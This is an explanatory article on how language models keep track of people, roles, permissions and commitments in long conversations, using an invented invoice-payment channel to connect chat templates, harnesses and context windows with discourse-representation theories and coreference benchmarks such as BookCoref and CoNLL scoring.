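# How language models keep track of people, things and roles in long conversations

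## Entities, roles and how a model reads a conversation

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next piece. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained further on conversations. To reply sensibly, they have to keep track of who and what the conversation is about.

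Linguists have long had terms for parts of this task. An entity is any person, object, record or agent that a conversation can refer to more than once. A mention is a word or phrase that refers to an entity, such as a name, a description or a pronoun. Coreference is the relation between two mentions of the same entity. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates it with a sentence that names a chief financial officer, Victoria Chen, and then refers to her as "her" and as a 38-year-old. Human readers connect the three mentions without noticing.

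A language model seldom has many people or things to keep track of in a short exchange with one person. It has more to track when a conversation runs for days, when several people take part, or when the model can act as well as talk. A model that can make payments, for example, may send money to the wrong person if it misreads who "she" is.

### An invented example

In this invented case, an AI assistant works in a company's team channel, where it can read messages and pay invoices through the accounts system. Dana, the finance lead, is allowed to approve payments. Sam Ortiz, an engineer, has promised to check invoice 114 by Friday. Sam Lee works for the supplier that sent the invoice. He can post in the channel but has no authority over the company's money.

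Dana approves payment of invoice 114. The assistant asks, "Shall I pay it now?" Before anyone answers, Dana withdraws the approval. Later, another colleague writes, "Sam says it's fine, go ahead."

A person in the office would hesitate at that last message and probably walk over to Dana's desk. The assistant has only the channel's text, in an unusual form.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it, sometimes in odd places, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that lets non-experts look inside a running model, notes that each model splits text in its own way and that the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A surname like Ortiz may also take more than one token, and the model then has to put the name together from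 its parts.

A chat also reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A template then joins the messages and inserts special markers between them. These markers, called role tags, label each stretch of text as system (standing instructions), user, assistant or tool output. They differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two older open models, share the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a tag with the speaker's role before every message. Hugging Face warns that these models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

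A few tokens mark whose turn it is. For many models, the software ends the sequence with the tag that opens an assistant message, and the model then writes the reply. If the software leaves the tag out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Developers can also write the first words of the reply after the tag, a technique called prefilling, and the model continues from there.

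OpenAI (2025) describes a fuller format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a start marker and a header that names the role, followed by a marker that introduces the content, the content itself and an end marker. The five roles, from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. When a tool returns a result, the header includes the tool's name, but it doesn't include a person's name when a person writes. The format assumes a single user, so messages from Dana, Sam Ortiz and Sam Lee in the invoice channel would typically all have the user role, with their names as ordinary text inside the messages.

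### Attention and what it cannot reach

Most current language models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models according to an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at one position using the vectors at other positions, giving some more weight than others. For example, when the model processes "it" in "Shall I pay it now?", attention can bring in information from "invoice 114" several messages earlier.

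The model's architecture lets each position draw on itself and on earlier positions, but never on later ones, whatever the text. So when Dana withdraws the approval of the invoice, the vectors at the original approval stay exactly as they were. The approval and the withdrawal are equally accessible to the model, and each time the question of payment comes up, it has to draw on both and give precedence to the later one.

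Researchers who study how models manage this rely on three ideas.

The residual stream is the series of vectors at one token position, one for each layer. It is in effect the model's running state for that token. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how models reconcile competing cues in program code, treats the residual stream as the main channel through which layers read and write information.

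A probe is a small, separate predictor, often linear, that researchers train to recover a labelled property from a vector inside the model. They most often train it on the residual stream, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. Researchers save a vector from a run on one text and write it over the corresponding vector in a run on another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome" but switches to "Paris" when it receives a vector from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, so that vector was enough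 to change the answer.

In the example of the two Sams, a probe might identify which man the message refers to from the vectors at "Sam". Replacing those vectors with the ones from a message about the other Sam would test whether the assistant's next action depends on them.

### The harness and the context window

A model by itself only produces text. To pay an invoice, it needs a harness, the software that assembles its input, runs its tools and stores its history. Anthropic uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for the system that enables a model to act as an agent, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* separates them. There, the scaffolding is the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and the harness is the program that repeatedly queries the model, carries out its tool calls and ends the run. The broader sense is more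 useful for working out what information a model had, since both parts shape its input.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such a loop in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything again, repeating this until the model returns a message for the user. When the user replies, the harness sends the earlier messages and tool calls again, with the reply at the end. Each request is complete in itself, though servers may save earlier computation to avoid repeating it. An assistant that works this way "remembers" Dana's approval only because the harness keeps sending it.

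That gives the harness a good deal of influence over what the model can keep track of. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts several others. One, tagged as developer, sets out which files the agent may touch and when it must ask before running a command. Another gives the current folder and the type of command line in use, and is tagged as user although no user typed it. A role tag therefore records the role the harness assigned to a piece of text, which usually, but not always, matches who wrote it.

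Codex also avoids editing old messages. If the permissions change during a conversation, the harness adds a new message in the same format as the original and leaves the original in place. It does this so that the server can reuse earlier computation, which is possible only if the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The prompt then contains two statements of what the model may do, and the model has to follow the second. This is the same problem as Dana's withdrawn approval, except that here the software creates it by design.

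Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't always stay in the history. OpenAI tells developers who run gpt-oss to drop it from later input once the model has given its final answer, and to keep it only while the model is in the middle of calling tools. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. Suppose the invoice assistant reasons that "Sam" must be Sam Lee, but replies only "Thanks, noted." At the next turn, without that reasoning, the model has to work out again who Sam is from the messages, and may reach a different answer.

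The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its own output, so the whole input has to fit inside it. Anthropic compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that 200,000 tokens make about 500 pages, so one million make about 2,500.

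A team channel might take months to fill that much space. An agent that opens files and searches records can fill it far sooner because, as Bolin points out, it may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the output of every call is added to the prompt. Even before the limit, accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. Near the limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version so that work can continue.

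### What the assistant has to get right

In the earlier example, "Sam says it's fine, go ahead," two people have the first name Sam, so the assistant has to work out which one is meant. If it can't tell from the message alone, it is sensible to ask.

The model also has to link each fact to the right Sam. This internal link between an entity and a fact stated about it is called binding. One Sam is an engineer who has agreed to check the invoice, and the other works for the supplier that wants to be paid. If the model links these facts to the wrong Sam, the supplier's reassurance looks like the result of an internal check.

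The model also needs state tracking, which means working out the present situation from a starting point and a series of changes. Here, the invoice goes from unapproved to approved and back. Both of Dana's messages contain the word "approve" or something close to it, and a model that relies only on the first will pay an invoice that the finance lead has put on hold.

Speaker attribution assigns each statement to the person or agent that made it. If Sam Lee had posted "Dana has approved this", the statement would have been about Dana but made by Lee, and it would have been much weaker evidence of approval than the same news from Dana. The model also has to keep track of what it wrote itself. The assistant asked "Shall I pay it now?" and nobody answered. If the model loses track of having written that question, it can mistake it for a colleague's request to make the payment.

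A commitment is a claim or promise that a particular speaker can be held to. Sam Ortiz has committed only to checking the invoice by Friday. He hasn't promised that it will be correct. If there is no news by the end of Friday, he is the person to ask.

A principal is a party whose instructions the model is meant to act on. A permission is a principal's grant to do a particular thing, and it has a scope and an end. Dana's permission covered invoice 114 and ended when she withdrew it. Sam Ortiz may well be entitled to give the assistant other work, but he cannot release a payment, and neither can Sam Lee, however reasonable his messages sound.

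These answers depend on one another. A model that picks the wrong Sam will attach the wrong facts to the name, follow up with the wrong person on Friday, and perhaps treat a supplier as if he had an engineer's standing in the company.

Summarizing a conversation's history can remove details about who did what. Suppose the harness compacts the channel and keeps the line "Invoice 114: payment approved, Sam to check by Friday." Everything in that line was once true, but it leaves out that the approval was withdrawn, who gave it, and which Sam is to do the checking. If the model receives nothing else about the invoice, it can't tell that anything is missing.

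## What theories of discourse say a listener must record

Anyone who has read the channel's messages can list the faults in the record "Invoice 114: payment approved, Sam to check by Friday", but it is harder to say what a good record must contain in general. Linguists and philosophers have worked on that question since the late 1960s. Most had human listeners in mind, though one of the earliest wrote about a machine.

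### When a phrase opens an entry

In 1969 the linguist Lauri Karttunen, in *Discourse Referents*, imagined a device that reads a text, stores its content and answers questions about it. He thought it impractical for the time being but worth studying in the abstract. The device would keep a file with a record for each individual in the text, and it would have to notice when a phrase brings in somebody or something new. Karttunen took proper names to be the easy case: a name that hasn't come up before belongs to a new person, and otherwise the device looks up the old record. (Two men called Sam are enough to break that rule.)

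Indefinite phrases such as "a car" are harder because they only sometimes introduce something that later sentences can refer to. A speaker who says "Bill has a car" can go on with "It is black", but the same continuation makes no sense after "Bill doesn't have a car". The positive sentence creates what Karttunen called a discourse referent, an entry that the listener opens for an entity and adds later facts to. He had already used the term in *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?* (1968). By his definition, an indefinite phrase establishes a referent exactly when it justifies a later pronoun or definite phrase that refers back to it. The entity doesn't have to exist. "Bill saw a unicorn" establishes a referent, so the next sentence can be "The unicorn had a gold mane".

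Negation usually blocks the entry because "Bill doesn't have a car" means that Bill has no car at all, so a later "it" would have nothing to refer to. More generally, Karttunen held that a listener opens a lasting entry when the speaker asserts, implies or presupposes that the clause around the phrase is true. (He added a condition for words like "every", which can make the phrase stand for a different thing each time.) The listener therefore has to judge whether the speaker is treating the clause as true before knowing whether to open an entry, and that often depends on the verb. The table applies his rules to the invoice.

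| Sentence | Does "an error" open an entry? |
|---|---|
| Sam found an error. | Yes |
| Sam didn't find an error. | Usually not |
| Sam managed to find an error. | Yes |
| Sam failed to find an error. | No |
| Sam didn't fail to find an error. | Yes |
| Sam didn't realize there was an error. | Yes |
| Sam wants to find an error. | Only while the talk stays on what he wants |
| Did Sam find an error? | No |
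| Dana says there is an error. | Yes for Dana, undecided for the speaker |

The sentence "Bill didn't find a misprint" is ambiguous. It can mean that he found none, or that he missed a particular misprint. With the second meaning, "Can you find it?" is a sensible follow-up.

Some entries are temporary. "You must write a letter to your parents" doesn't establish that any letter exists, yet the speaker can continue with "It has to be sent by airmail" because that sentence is still about what must happen. Wishes and suppositions work the same way. After "I wish Mary had a car," a speaker can say "She would take me to work in it" but not "I will drive it." Karttunen concluded that his device must track the status of its referents and delete them when they lapse.

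Karttunen's device would also have to separate referents that exist for the speaker from those that exist only for somebody else. If Bill says he saw a lion on the street, the lion has an entry in the world as Bill sees it, but a speaker who reports what Bill said may not believe there was a lion.

People follow some of these rules more firmly than others. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, showed English speakers a context and asked which of two continuations made more sense. For "didn't" and "failed to", the answers were what Karttunen would expect. After "wants to" and "doubt", people often chose the continuation that referred back to something the rules say was never introduced. For example, after "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many accepted "It is very noisy at night", apparently reading the noise as a reason for the doubt.

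### File cards and discourse representation structures

In the early 1980s Irene Heim and Hans Kamp independently built full theories of meaning around such entries. Heim's version, file change semantics, compares the listener to a clerk with a card file. The clerk starts a new card for an indefinite phrase and updates an old card for a definite one. In *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, Zeevat traces the image to Karttunen and to the cards on which historians collect results about a topic, with cross-references to other cards.

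For Heim, the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the listener's file. Suppose someone in the channel writes, "A supplier sent an invoice. Dana approved it." The first sentence adds card 1, which reads "is a supplier, sent 2", and card 2, which reads "is an invoice, 1 sent it". If Dana is new to the reader, the second sentence adds card 3, which reads "approved 2", and "3 approved it" is added to card 2.

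Her theory depends on a novelty condition. Köpping's *A novel account of Novelty (and a familiar account of Familiarity)* states it as a rule that the index of an indefinite description must not match any index already established. The listener therefore needs two cards for "An invoice came on Monday. An invoice came on Tuesday," even though the sentences look alike.

Kamp's version is discourse representation theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) describes it, the listener builds a structure with two parts, a set of discourse referents and a set of conditions on them. The opening sentence about the supplier gives this:

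```
[x, y : supplier(x), invoice(y), sent(x, y)]
```

The structure is true if there is some way of matching *x* and *y* to actual things so that every condition holds. "Dana approved it" has a structure of its own, in which a question mark shows that *v*, the referent for "it", still needs an antecedent:

```
[z, v? : Dana(z), approved(z, v)]
```

The listener merges the two structures and then looks for something to equate with *v*. Choosing the invoice, *v = y*, gives the final result:

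```
merged:    [x, y, z, v? : supplier(x), invoice(y), sent(x, y), Dana(z), approved(z, v)]
resolved:  [x, y, z : supplier(x), invoice(y), sent(x, y), Dana(z), approved(z, y)]
```

The notation doesn't force that choice. The structure would be equally well-formed with *v = x*, which would mean that Dana approved the supplier and not the invoice. That reading is also plausible, because finance departments approve both. The theory determines which entries a pronoun can refer to, but the listener must choose among them by other means.

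The rule about reach is called accessibility. "Dana hasn't approved an invoice" puts one structure inside another:

```
[z : Dana(z), ¬[y : invoice(y), approved(z, y)]]
```

Conditions in the inner structure can use *z*, but nothing outside it can use *y*, so the "it" in a later "It is overdue" can't refer to an invoice. Kamp didn't have to add a separate rule for this, because evaluating the inner structure means extending a matching for the outer one. *z* therefore already has a value in the inner structure, while *y* has no value outside it.

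Conditionals also use inner structures. "If Dana approves an invoice, the assistant pays it" becomes:

```
[z, m : Dana(z), assistant(m),
   [y : invoice(y), approves(z, y)] ⇒ [ : pays(m, y)]]
```

This condition is true if every way of satisfying the left-hand structure extends to a way of satisfying the right-hand one. It therefore covers every invoice that Dana approves, although the sentence contains only the phrase "an invoice". In Kamp's account, the phrase has no quantifying force of its own and takes it from its context. A standing permission has the same form. It does not imply that any invoice has been approved, so a record that moved *y* out of the condition would contain an approval that Dana never gave.

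Withdrawal is more awkward, since merging only adds. When Dana changes her mind, *approved(z, y)* remains true as a statement about the past. One way to represent the change is to give the approval an entry of its own:

```
[y, z, a : invoice(y), Dana(z), approval(a), covers(a, y), gave(z, a), withdrew(z, a)]
```

No condition here states whether the approval is in force now. The listener has to work that out from the events of giving and withdrawing it and the order in which they happened, so the record also needs entries for times.

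Both theories have trouble with cases that listeners find easy. "Either there is no error in the invoice or it is well hidden" is good English, even though "it" refers to an error mentioned only under negation. Karttunen observed that "John didn't fail to find an answer" opens an entry for the answer, but if the sentence is written with two negation signs, basic discourse representation theory puts the answer two structures deep, where later pronouns can't reach it. Fraurud (1990) questions the decisive role that such theories give to definiteness. A message can begin with "The shipping charge is wrong" even if nobody has mentioned the charge, and readers make a new card for it and connect it to the invoice instead of looking for an old one. Zeevat argues that Heim and Kamp both departed from the file-card image to handle logical complexity, and that they didn't need to.

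### Which entry a pronoun picks out

*Centering* (1995), by Barbara Grosz, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein, addresses the choice among reachable entries with a theory of how one utterance connects with the next. Each utterance has a list of forward-looking centers, which are the entities it mentions, ranked by prominence. In English the subject normally comes first, then the objects, then everything else. Every utterance after the first also has a single backward-looking center, which is its main link to what came before. This is the highest-ranked entity on the previous utterance's list that the new utterance mentions again.

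The theory has two rules. First, if a speaker uses a pronoun for anything on the previous utterance's list, they should use one for the backward-looking center. Second, speakers prefer to continue (keep the same backward-looking center and rank it first) rather than retain (keep it but rank something else first), and prefer to retain rather than shift to a different center.

Take three messages in a row:

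1. Sam Ortiz opened the invoice.
2. He asked Sam Lee about it.
3. He needs an answer by Friday.

The list for message 1 is Ortiz, then invoice. Message 2 mentions both again, so its backward-looking center is Ortiz, and its list is Ortiz, Lee, invoice. In message 3, "he" could be either man. If "he" is Ortiz, the center stays the same and ranks first, so the transition is a continue. If "he" is Lee, the center changes and the transition is a shift. Centering therefore favors Ortiz, while a reader who took the last man mentioned would choose Lee.

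This is only a default. If message 3 had been "He replied within the hour", most readers would take "he" to mean Lee, because people who get questions are the ones who reply. Centering would still rank Ortiz first, so a listener needs to know how such exchanges usually go as well as have a ranking.

Grosz and Candace Sidner had earlier analyzed longer stretches of talk in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986). They divide a conversation into segments, each with a purpose that may serve a larger purpose. The listener keeps a stack of focus spaces, one for each open segment, containing that segment's purpose and the entities under discussion. The listener adds a space to the top of the stack when a new sub-topic begins and removes it when the sub-topic is complete.

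Suppose the channel is discussing whether to pay invoice 114 when someone reports that a server is down. Ortiz restarts it. Dana then writes, "So can it go out today?" The server came up more recently, but that segment has closed, so the invoice is in focus again and "it" refers to the invoice. Purposes matter even more for a message like "go ahead", which contains no noun. A reader can tell what it authorizes only from the purpose still open. If the restart were waiting for a decision when the message arrived, "go ahead" might authorize the restart instead of the payment.

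A stack suits orderly conversations, but in a team channel, threads overlap and nobody announces that one has ended. In *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure* (1996), Marilyn Walker proposed replacing the stack with a cache, a small store of recently used items. Older items have to be retrieved from longer-term memory. On her view, a long enough interruption can push the invoice out of the cache.

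### Who is committed to what

The philosopher Charles Hamblin thought that a dialogue needs a separate record for each participant. In *Fallacies* (1970), he gave every speaker a commitment store, a public list of the statements that speaker has made or accepted. A speaker can be committed to a statement without believing it.

Hamblin's games have explicit rules for changing the stores. In one two-player game, a statement goes into the speaker's store at once. It also goes into the hearer's store unless the hearer denies it, declines to commit or asks for a reason. A player can remove a statement from their own store by declaring "no commitment" to it. If Sam Lee posts "The invoice is correct" and Dana doesn't respond, Hamblin's rules commit her to it too. That is reasonable between two people in the middle of an argument, but in a channel Dana may be away and not have seen the message.

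Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe refined the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They distinguish assertions, which a speaker must defend if asked, from concessions, which the speaker need not defend but others may use in their arguments. If Ortiz writes, "Fine, say the hours are right, the rate is still wrong", he has conceded the hours for the sake of argument. An assistant that later reports "Sam Ortiz confirmed the hours" misrepresents his concession as an assertion.

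Walton and Krabbe treat commitment as fundamentally commitment to a course of action, so Ortiz's promise to check the invoice belongs in the same framework as his claims about it. They also tie the rules for retraction to the type of dialogue. Participants take on different obligations in a joint inquiry, a negotiation and a quarrel, and a suggestion is much easier to withdraw than an offer that the other side has accepted.

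### Shared records and what they hide

Robert Stalnaker begins with the common ground, which is what the participants all accept for the purposes of the conversation and recognize each other as accepting. One can represent it by the set *c* of possible situations it leaves open. In a 1978 passage quoted in *Dynamic Contexts*, Stalnaker proposes that an assertion removes from *c* every situation incompatible with what the speaker said, provided that nobody objects. If *p* is the set of situations in which the statement is true, the new set is *c ∩ p*.

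The same passage distinguishes the content of an assertion from the event of making it. The fact that the utterance occurred enters the context first, and the content has its effect only afterward. So if Dana says that the invoice is correct, the fact that she said so enters the record as soon as people have heard her, but whether the claim itself enters depends on how they respond.

Disagreement shows most clearly why a listener needs both entries, one for the report that someone said something and one for its content. If Dana says *p* and Lee says not-*p*, the listener can record both reports as true, but accepting both contents would rule out every possibility, because *p* and not-*p* are never true in the same situation.

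Retraction is another reason to record more than *c ∩ p*. Suppose everyone accepts *p* because Dana and Ortiz have each asserted it, and Dana then takes her statement back. The listener should now ask whether Ortiz still stands by his. But *c ∩ p* is the same set whether one of them asserted *p* or both did, so a listener who recorded only that set can't tell whether Ortiz asserted *p* too. The listener also can't restore the situations that the assertion removed, because the set doesn't preserve the earlier *c*.

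Donka Farkas and Kim Bruce combined the approaches in *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions* (2010). Their model has a list of commitments for each participant, a shared common ground, and a place for unanswered proposals. The following exchange shows the lists and the common ground.

| Message | Lee's commitments | Dana's commitments | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee: "The invoice is correct." | It is correct | None | Lee said so |
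| Dana: "No, the shipping charge is wrong." | It is correct | It is wrong | Each said so; they disagree |
| Lee: "You're right, I'll send a new one." | It is wrong; he will send a new one | It is wrong | It is wrong; Lee has promised a new one |

David Lewis put more into the shared record. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) compares a conversation to a baseball game with a running score. The conversational score includes what the participants presuppose, how precise they need to be and which things are most salient. In one of his examples, one cat is in the room and another is in New Zealand. Once the conversation turns to the one in New Zealand, "the cat" refers to that cat.

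A conversational score, unlike a baseball score, tends to change so as to make what people say acceptable. Lewis called this accommodation. If a speaker mentions "the approval" and nobody has heard of one, cooperative listeners usually assume that there was one and carry on. This saves colleagues a lot of explaining. It also means that Sam Lee could get an approval into the record by writing "Please pay today, now that the approval has come through", without asserting that Dana gave one.

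### Authority and other gaps

The theories differ on what form the record takes. Kamp's requires a mental structure with an entry for each thing. Stalnaker's basic model has only a set of situations, to which Heim added files. For the invoice assistant, the more practical difference is whether the theories keep one record for the group or one for each speaker. Karttunen had already seen that reported speech requires more than one record. When a colleague writes "Sam says it's fine", the colleague is committed to the claim that Sam said so. Neither Sam has written anything, so the message adds nothing to either man's record.

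These theories mostly leave out authority. Hamblin's rules for adding a statement don't depend on whether the speaker has any standing in the matter, so "The payment is approved" has the same effect from Lee as from Dana. Lewis came closer, because his score includes a boundary between what is permissible and what isn't, and he described a master who moves that boundary for a slave by declaring what the slave may do. But in his example, one person has all the authority and the other has none. The assistant has to deal with partial authority, permission that covers a single invoice, and people who claim to be passing on someone else's decision.

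The theories also assume that listeners know who is speaking. Listeners nearly always do in face-to-face conversation, but a model in a shared channel usually has only the names in the text to identify speakers.

### Five predictions for an imperfect record

The predictions below are inferences from these theories, and none of the theorists made them. The reasoning is that if a listener needs all of these entries, a system that keeps them imperfectly should make particular kinds of errors.

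1. **Errors rise when several entities fit one description.** "Sam" narrows the choice to the entries that satisfy it, and here there are two. Prominence, purpose and general knowledge have to do the rest, and each can point to the wrong man. What should matter most is the number of rivals for the same phrase. Ten people with ten different names should cause less trouble than two Sams.

2. **Negated, hypothetical and withdrawn content stays in force by mistake.** The word "approved" occurs in "Dana has not approved it" just as it does in the positive sentence. Treating the two differently takes extra work, and a provisional entry also needs an end. Schuster and Linzen found that the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 handled negated referents unsystematically.

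3. **Recent and prominent parties displace distant ones.** This follows from centering's ranking and, more strongly, from Walker's cache. There is already some evidence against a simple version of it. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, had people read short stories in which objects move between places. When readers had to state where an object ended up, accuracy fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the most complex ones they read, but how recently the object had appeared made no significant difference. Two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, stayed near the ceiling throughout. These stories were short enough to read in 40 seconds, so if distance does matter, it should show up in much longer histories.

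4. **Statements by different speakers merge into one record.** Keeping a store for each participant costs more than keeping one list of facts, and the difference is invisible as long as everyone agrees. The merging should show when people disagree, or when one of them retracts something that another still maintains. A system with a merged record would then attribute claims to the wrong person, or treat a proposal as a settled decision because nobody had answered it.

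5. **Once a statement is separated from its source, its authority cannot be recovered.** "Payment approved" could come from Dana or from Lee. If a record reduces both histories to those two words, no amount of later reasoning about the words can tell them apart. The system would need the original messages, or some detail in the statement that only Dana could have supplied.

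## Working out which person or thing a phrase refers to

Before a listener can add a fact to an entry, they have to decide which person or thing the fact is about. Computer scientists call this step coreference resolution and have worked on it since the 1960s. SHRDLU, an early program that Terry Winograd described in 1972, moved blocks around a simulated world in response to typed English. As Porada explains in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), SHRDLU had to resolve the pronouns in an instruction to determine which block to move. Most later tests check only whether a system groups together phrases that refer to the same person or thing, so a wrong answer lowers the system's score but doesn't lead to a wrong action.

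### Scoring a set of clusters

A coreference system first finds the mentions in a text, then sorts them into clusters, one for each entity. Take this passage from the invoice channel:

> Sam Ortiz opened the invoice. He thought the total was wrong, so he wrote to Sam Lee. Lee sent a new one.

There are five mentions of people. "Sam Ortiz", "He" and "he" belong in one cluster, and "Sam Lee" and "Lee" belong in another. Suppose a system treats the two Sams as one man and puts all five mentions in a single cluster. Researchers have three common ways to score that mistake.

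B-cubed goes through the mentions one at a time. For each mention, precision is the share of its predicted cluster that really belongs with it, and recall is the share of its true cluster that the system put with it. Each of Ortiz's three mentions sits in a cluster of five of which three are his, so its precision is 3/5. Each of Lee's two has a precision of 2/5. Recall is perfect, because the system separated nothing that belongs together. Averaging over the five mentions gives:

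```
precision = (3 × 3/5 + 2 × 2/5) / 5 = 0.52
recall    = 1.00
F1        = 2 × 0.52 × 1.00 / (0.52 + 1.00) = 0.68
```

(F1 is the usual way of combining precision and recall into one number.)

MUC counts links instead. Joining five mentions takes four links, and three of the four are right here. CEAF, in its usual version, pairs each predicted cluster with at most one true cluster and scores each pair as twice the number of shared mentions divided by the combined size of the two clusters. The merged cluster pairs best with Ortiz's, for a score of 2 × 3 / (5 + 3) = 0.75, and Lee's cluster is left unpaired.

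| Measure | Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | Links | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| B-cubed | Mentions | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CEAF | Entities | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| CoNLL score | Mean of the three F1s | | | 0.68 |

The CoNLL score is the unweighted average of the three scores, usually multiplied by 100. A system that has confused the only two people in the passage gets 68. The score is named after a conference whose 2012 competition made it standard. Porada notes that the field uses it almost everywhere, although nobody has given an empirical reason for choosing that particular average.

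The opposite mistake is to treat one person as two. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, counts the two kinds of mistake separately, as conflated entities and divided entities. In the channel, an assistant that conflates the Sams may write to the supplier about an internal check, while one that divides Ortiz in two may miss that the man who opened the invoice is the one who promised to check it.

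### From news articles to Winograd schemas

In 1978 Jerry Hobbs showed that simple rules about sentence structure and distance resolve many English pronouns. He also pointed out that many others depend on knowledge of the world, which he had no practical way to supply. Competitions in the 1990s and 2000s scored only certain kinds of entity, partly to avoid disputed cases. OntoNotes, the standard benchmark from the early 2010s, covered almost any noun phrase and some verbs.

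OntoNotes is now a poor guide to long conversations. Its documents average 467 tokens, little more than a page, because annotators worked on texts cut into parts. Porada cites evidence that its test texts overlap heavily with its training texts, and that systems trained on it do poorly with names that weren't in their training data. Datasets also define coreference differently, and the ranking of systems can change depending on which dataset a researcher uses.

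Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a harder kind of test in 2012, the Winograd schema. It is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy did not fit into the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase. If "small" is replaced with "large", "it" refers to the trophy. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a rule like Hobbs's gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. The original set had 273 such problems.

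By 2020, language models could solve most of the pronoun problems in the Winograd Schema Challenge. Trinh and Le (2018) replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used a language model to compute which sentence was more probable. This method was right about 64% of the time. Sakaguchi and colleagues (2020) then trained a larger model on Winogrande, which contains thousands of similar problems written by crowdworkers, and it answered 90% of the original Winograd problems correctly.

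That was a smaller advance for coreference than it sounds. Porada compared the two lines of research and found that methods that improved results on one kind of test did not necessarily improve them on the other. The schemas depend on judging which event is more plausible, and Porada also found that language models (mostly older ones) judged plausibility inconsistently. For example, they could rate "a person breathes" as highly plausible but not "a dentist breathes".

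GAP, a dataset Google researchers released in 2018, returned to ordinary prose. It has 8,908 pairs of a pronoun and a name, taken from Wikipedia passages where the pronoun could refer to either of two people. Masculine and feminine pronouns appear equally often because existing systems favored masculine ones. GAP is closer to the invoice channel than the trophy and suitcase example is, but the two people in each passage have different names, and the passages are short.

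### Whole books and the 2026 competition

*BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) tests coreference on whole books. Its test set labels every mention of every character in *Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*. The researchers also annotated 50 more books automatically for training. They tested smaller specialized systems rather than chat models, because having a chat model write out a whole book again with labels added would cost too much.

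The best on whole books was Longdoc, with a CoNLL score of 67.0. It reads in order, adds each mention to a running set of entities and keeps a cache of recent ones, rather like the cache that Walker proposed for human listeners. On the same three books cut into 1,500-token pieces, Longdoc scored 77.1. A rival system, Maverick, did better than Longdoc on the pieces and lost far more on the whole books:

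| Maverick, after training | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF | CoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500-token pieces | 92.7 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| Whole books | 94.3 | 55.3 | 33.4 | 61.0 |

MUC rises while the other two scores fall sharply. This can happen partly because merging two characters barely lowers MUC. A character in these books has 359 mentions on average. If a system merges two such characters, 717 links hold the combined cluster together and 716 of them are right, so MUC precision for the cluster is 99.9%. B-cubed precision for each of the 718 mentions is only 50%. A system can therefore score above 90 on MUC while confusing characters with one another on a large scale.

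Longdoc scored lowest on *Pride and Prejudice*, at 63.9, and highest on *Siddhartha*, at 74.0. Martinelli and colleagues had expected the Austen novel to be hard because it is dense with characters and pronouns. The low score fits the prediction that rival candidates cause errors, but the novel is also by far the longest of the three, and the scores don't separate the two causes. Some of the same researchers have since described a more general system in *xCoRe* (Martinelli, Gatti and Navigli, 2025), so 67.0 is best read as a mid-2025 result.

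The organizers of CRAC, a yearly competition in coreference across many languages, added a track for large language models in 2025, as Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*. One team took second place in that track mainly by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a few worked examples, which Sajid, Latif and colleagues describe in *Few-Shot Multilingual Coreference Resolution Using Long-Context Large Language Models*.

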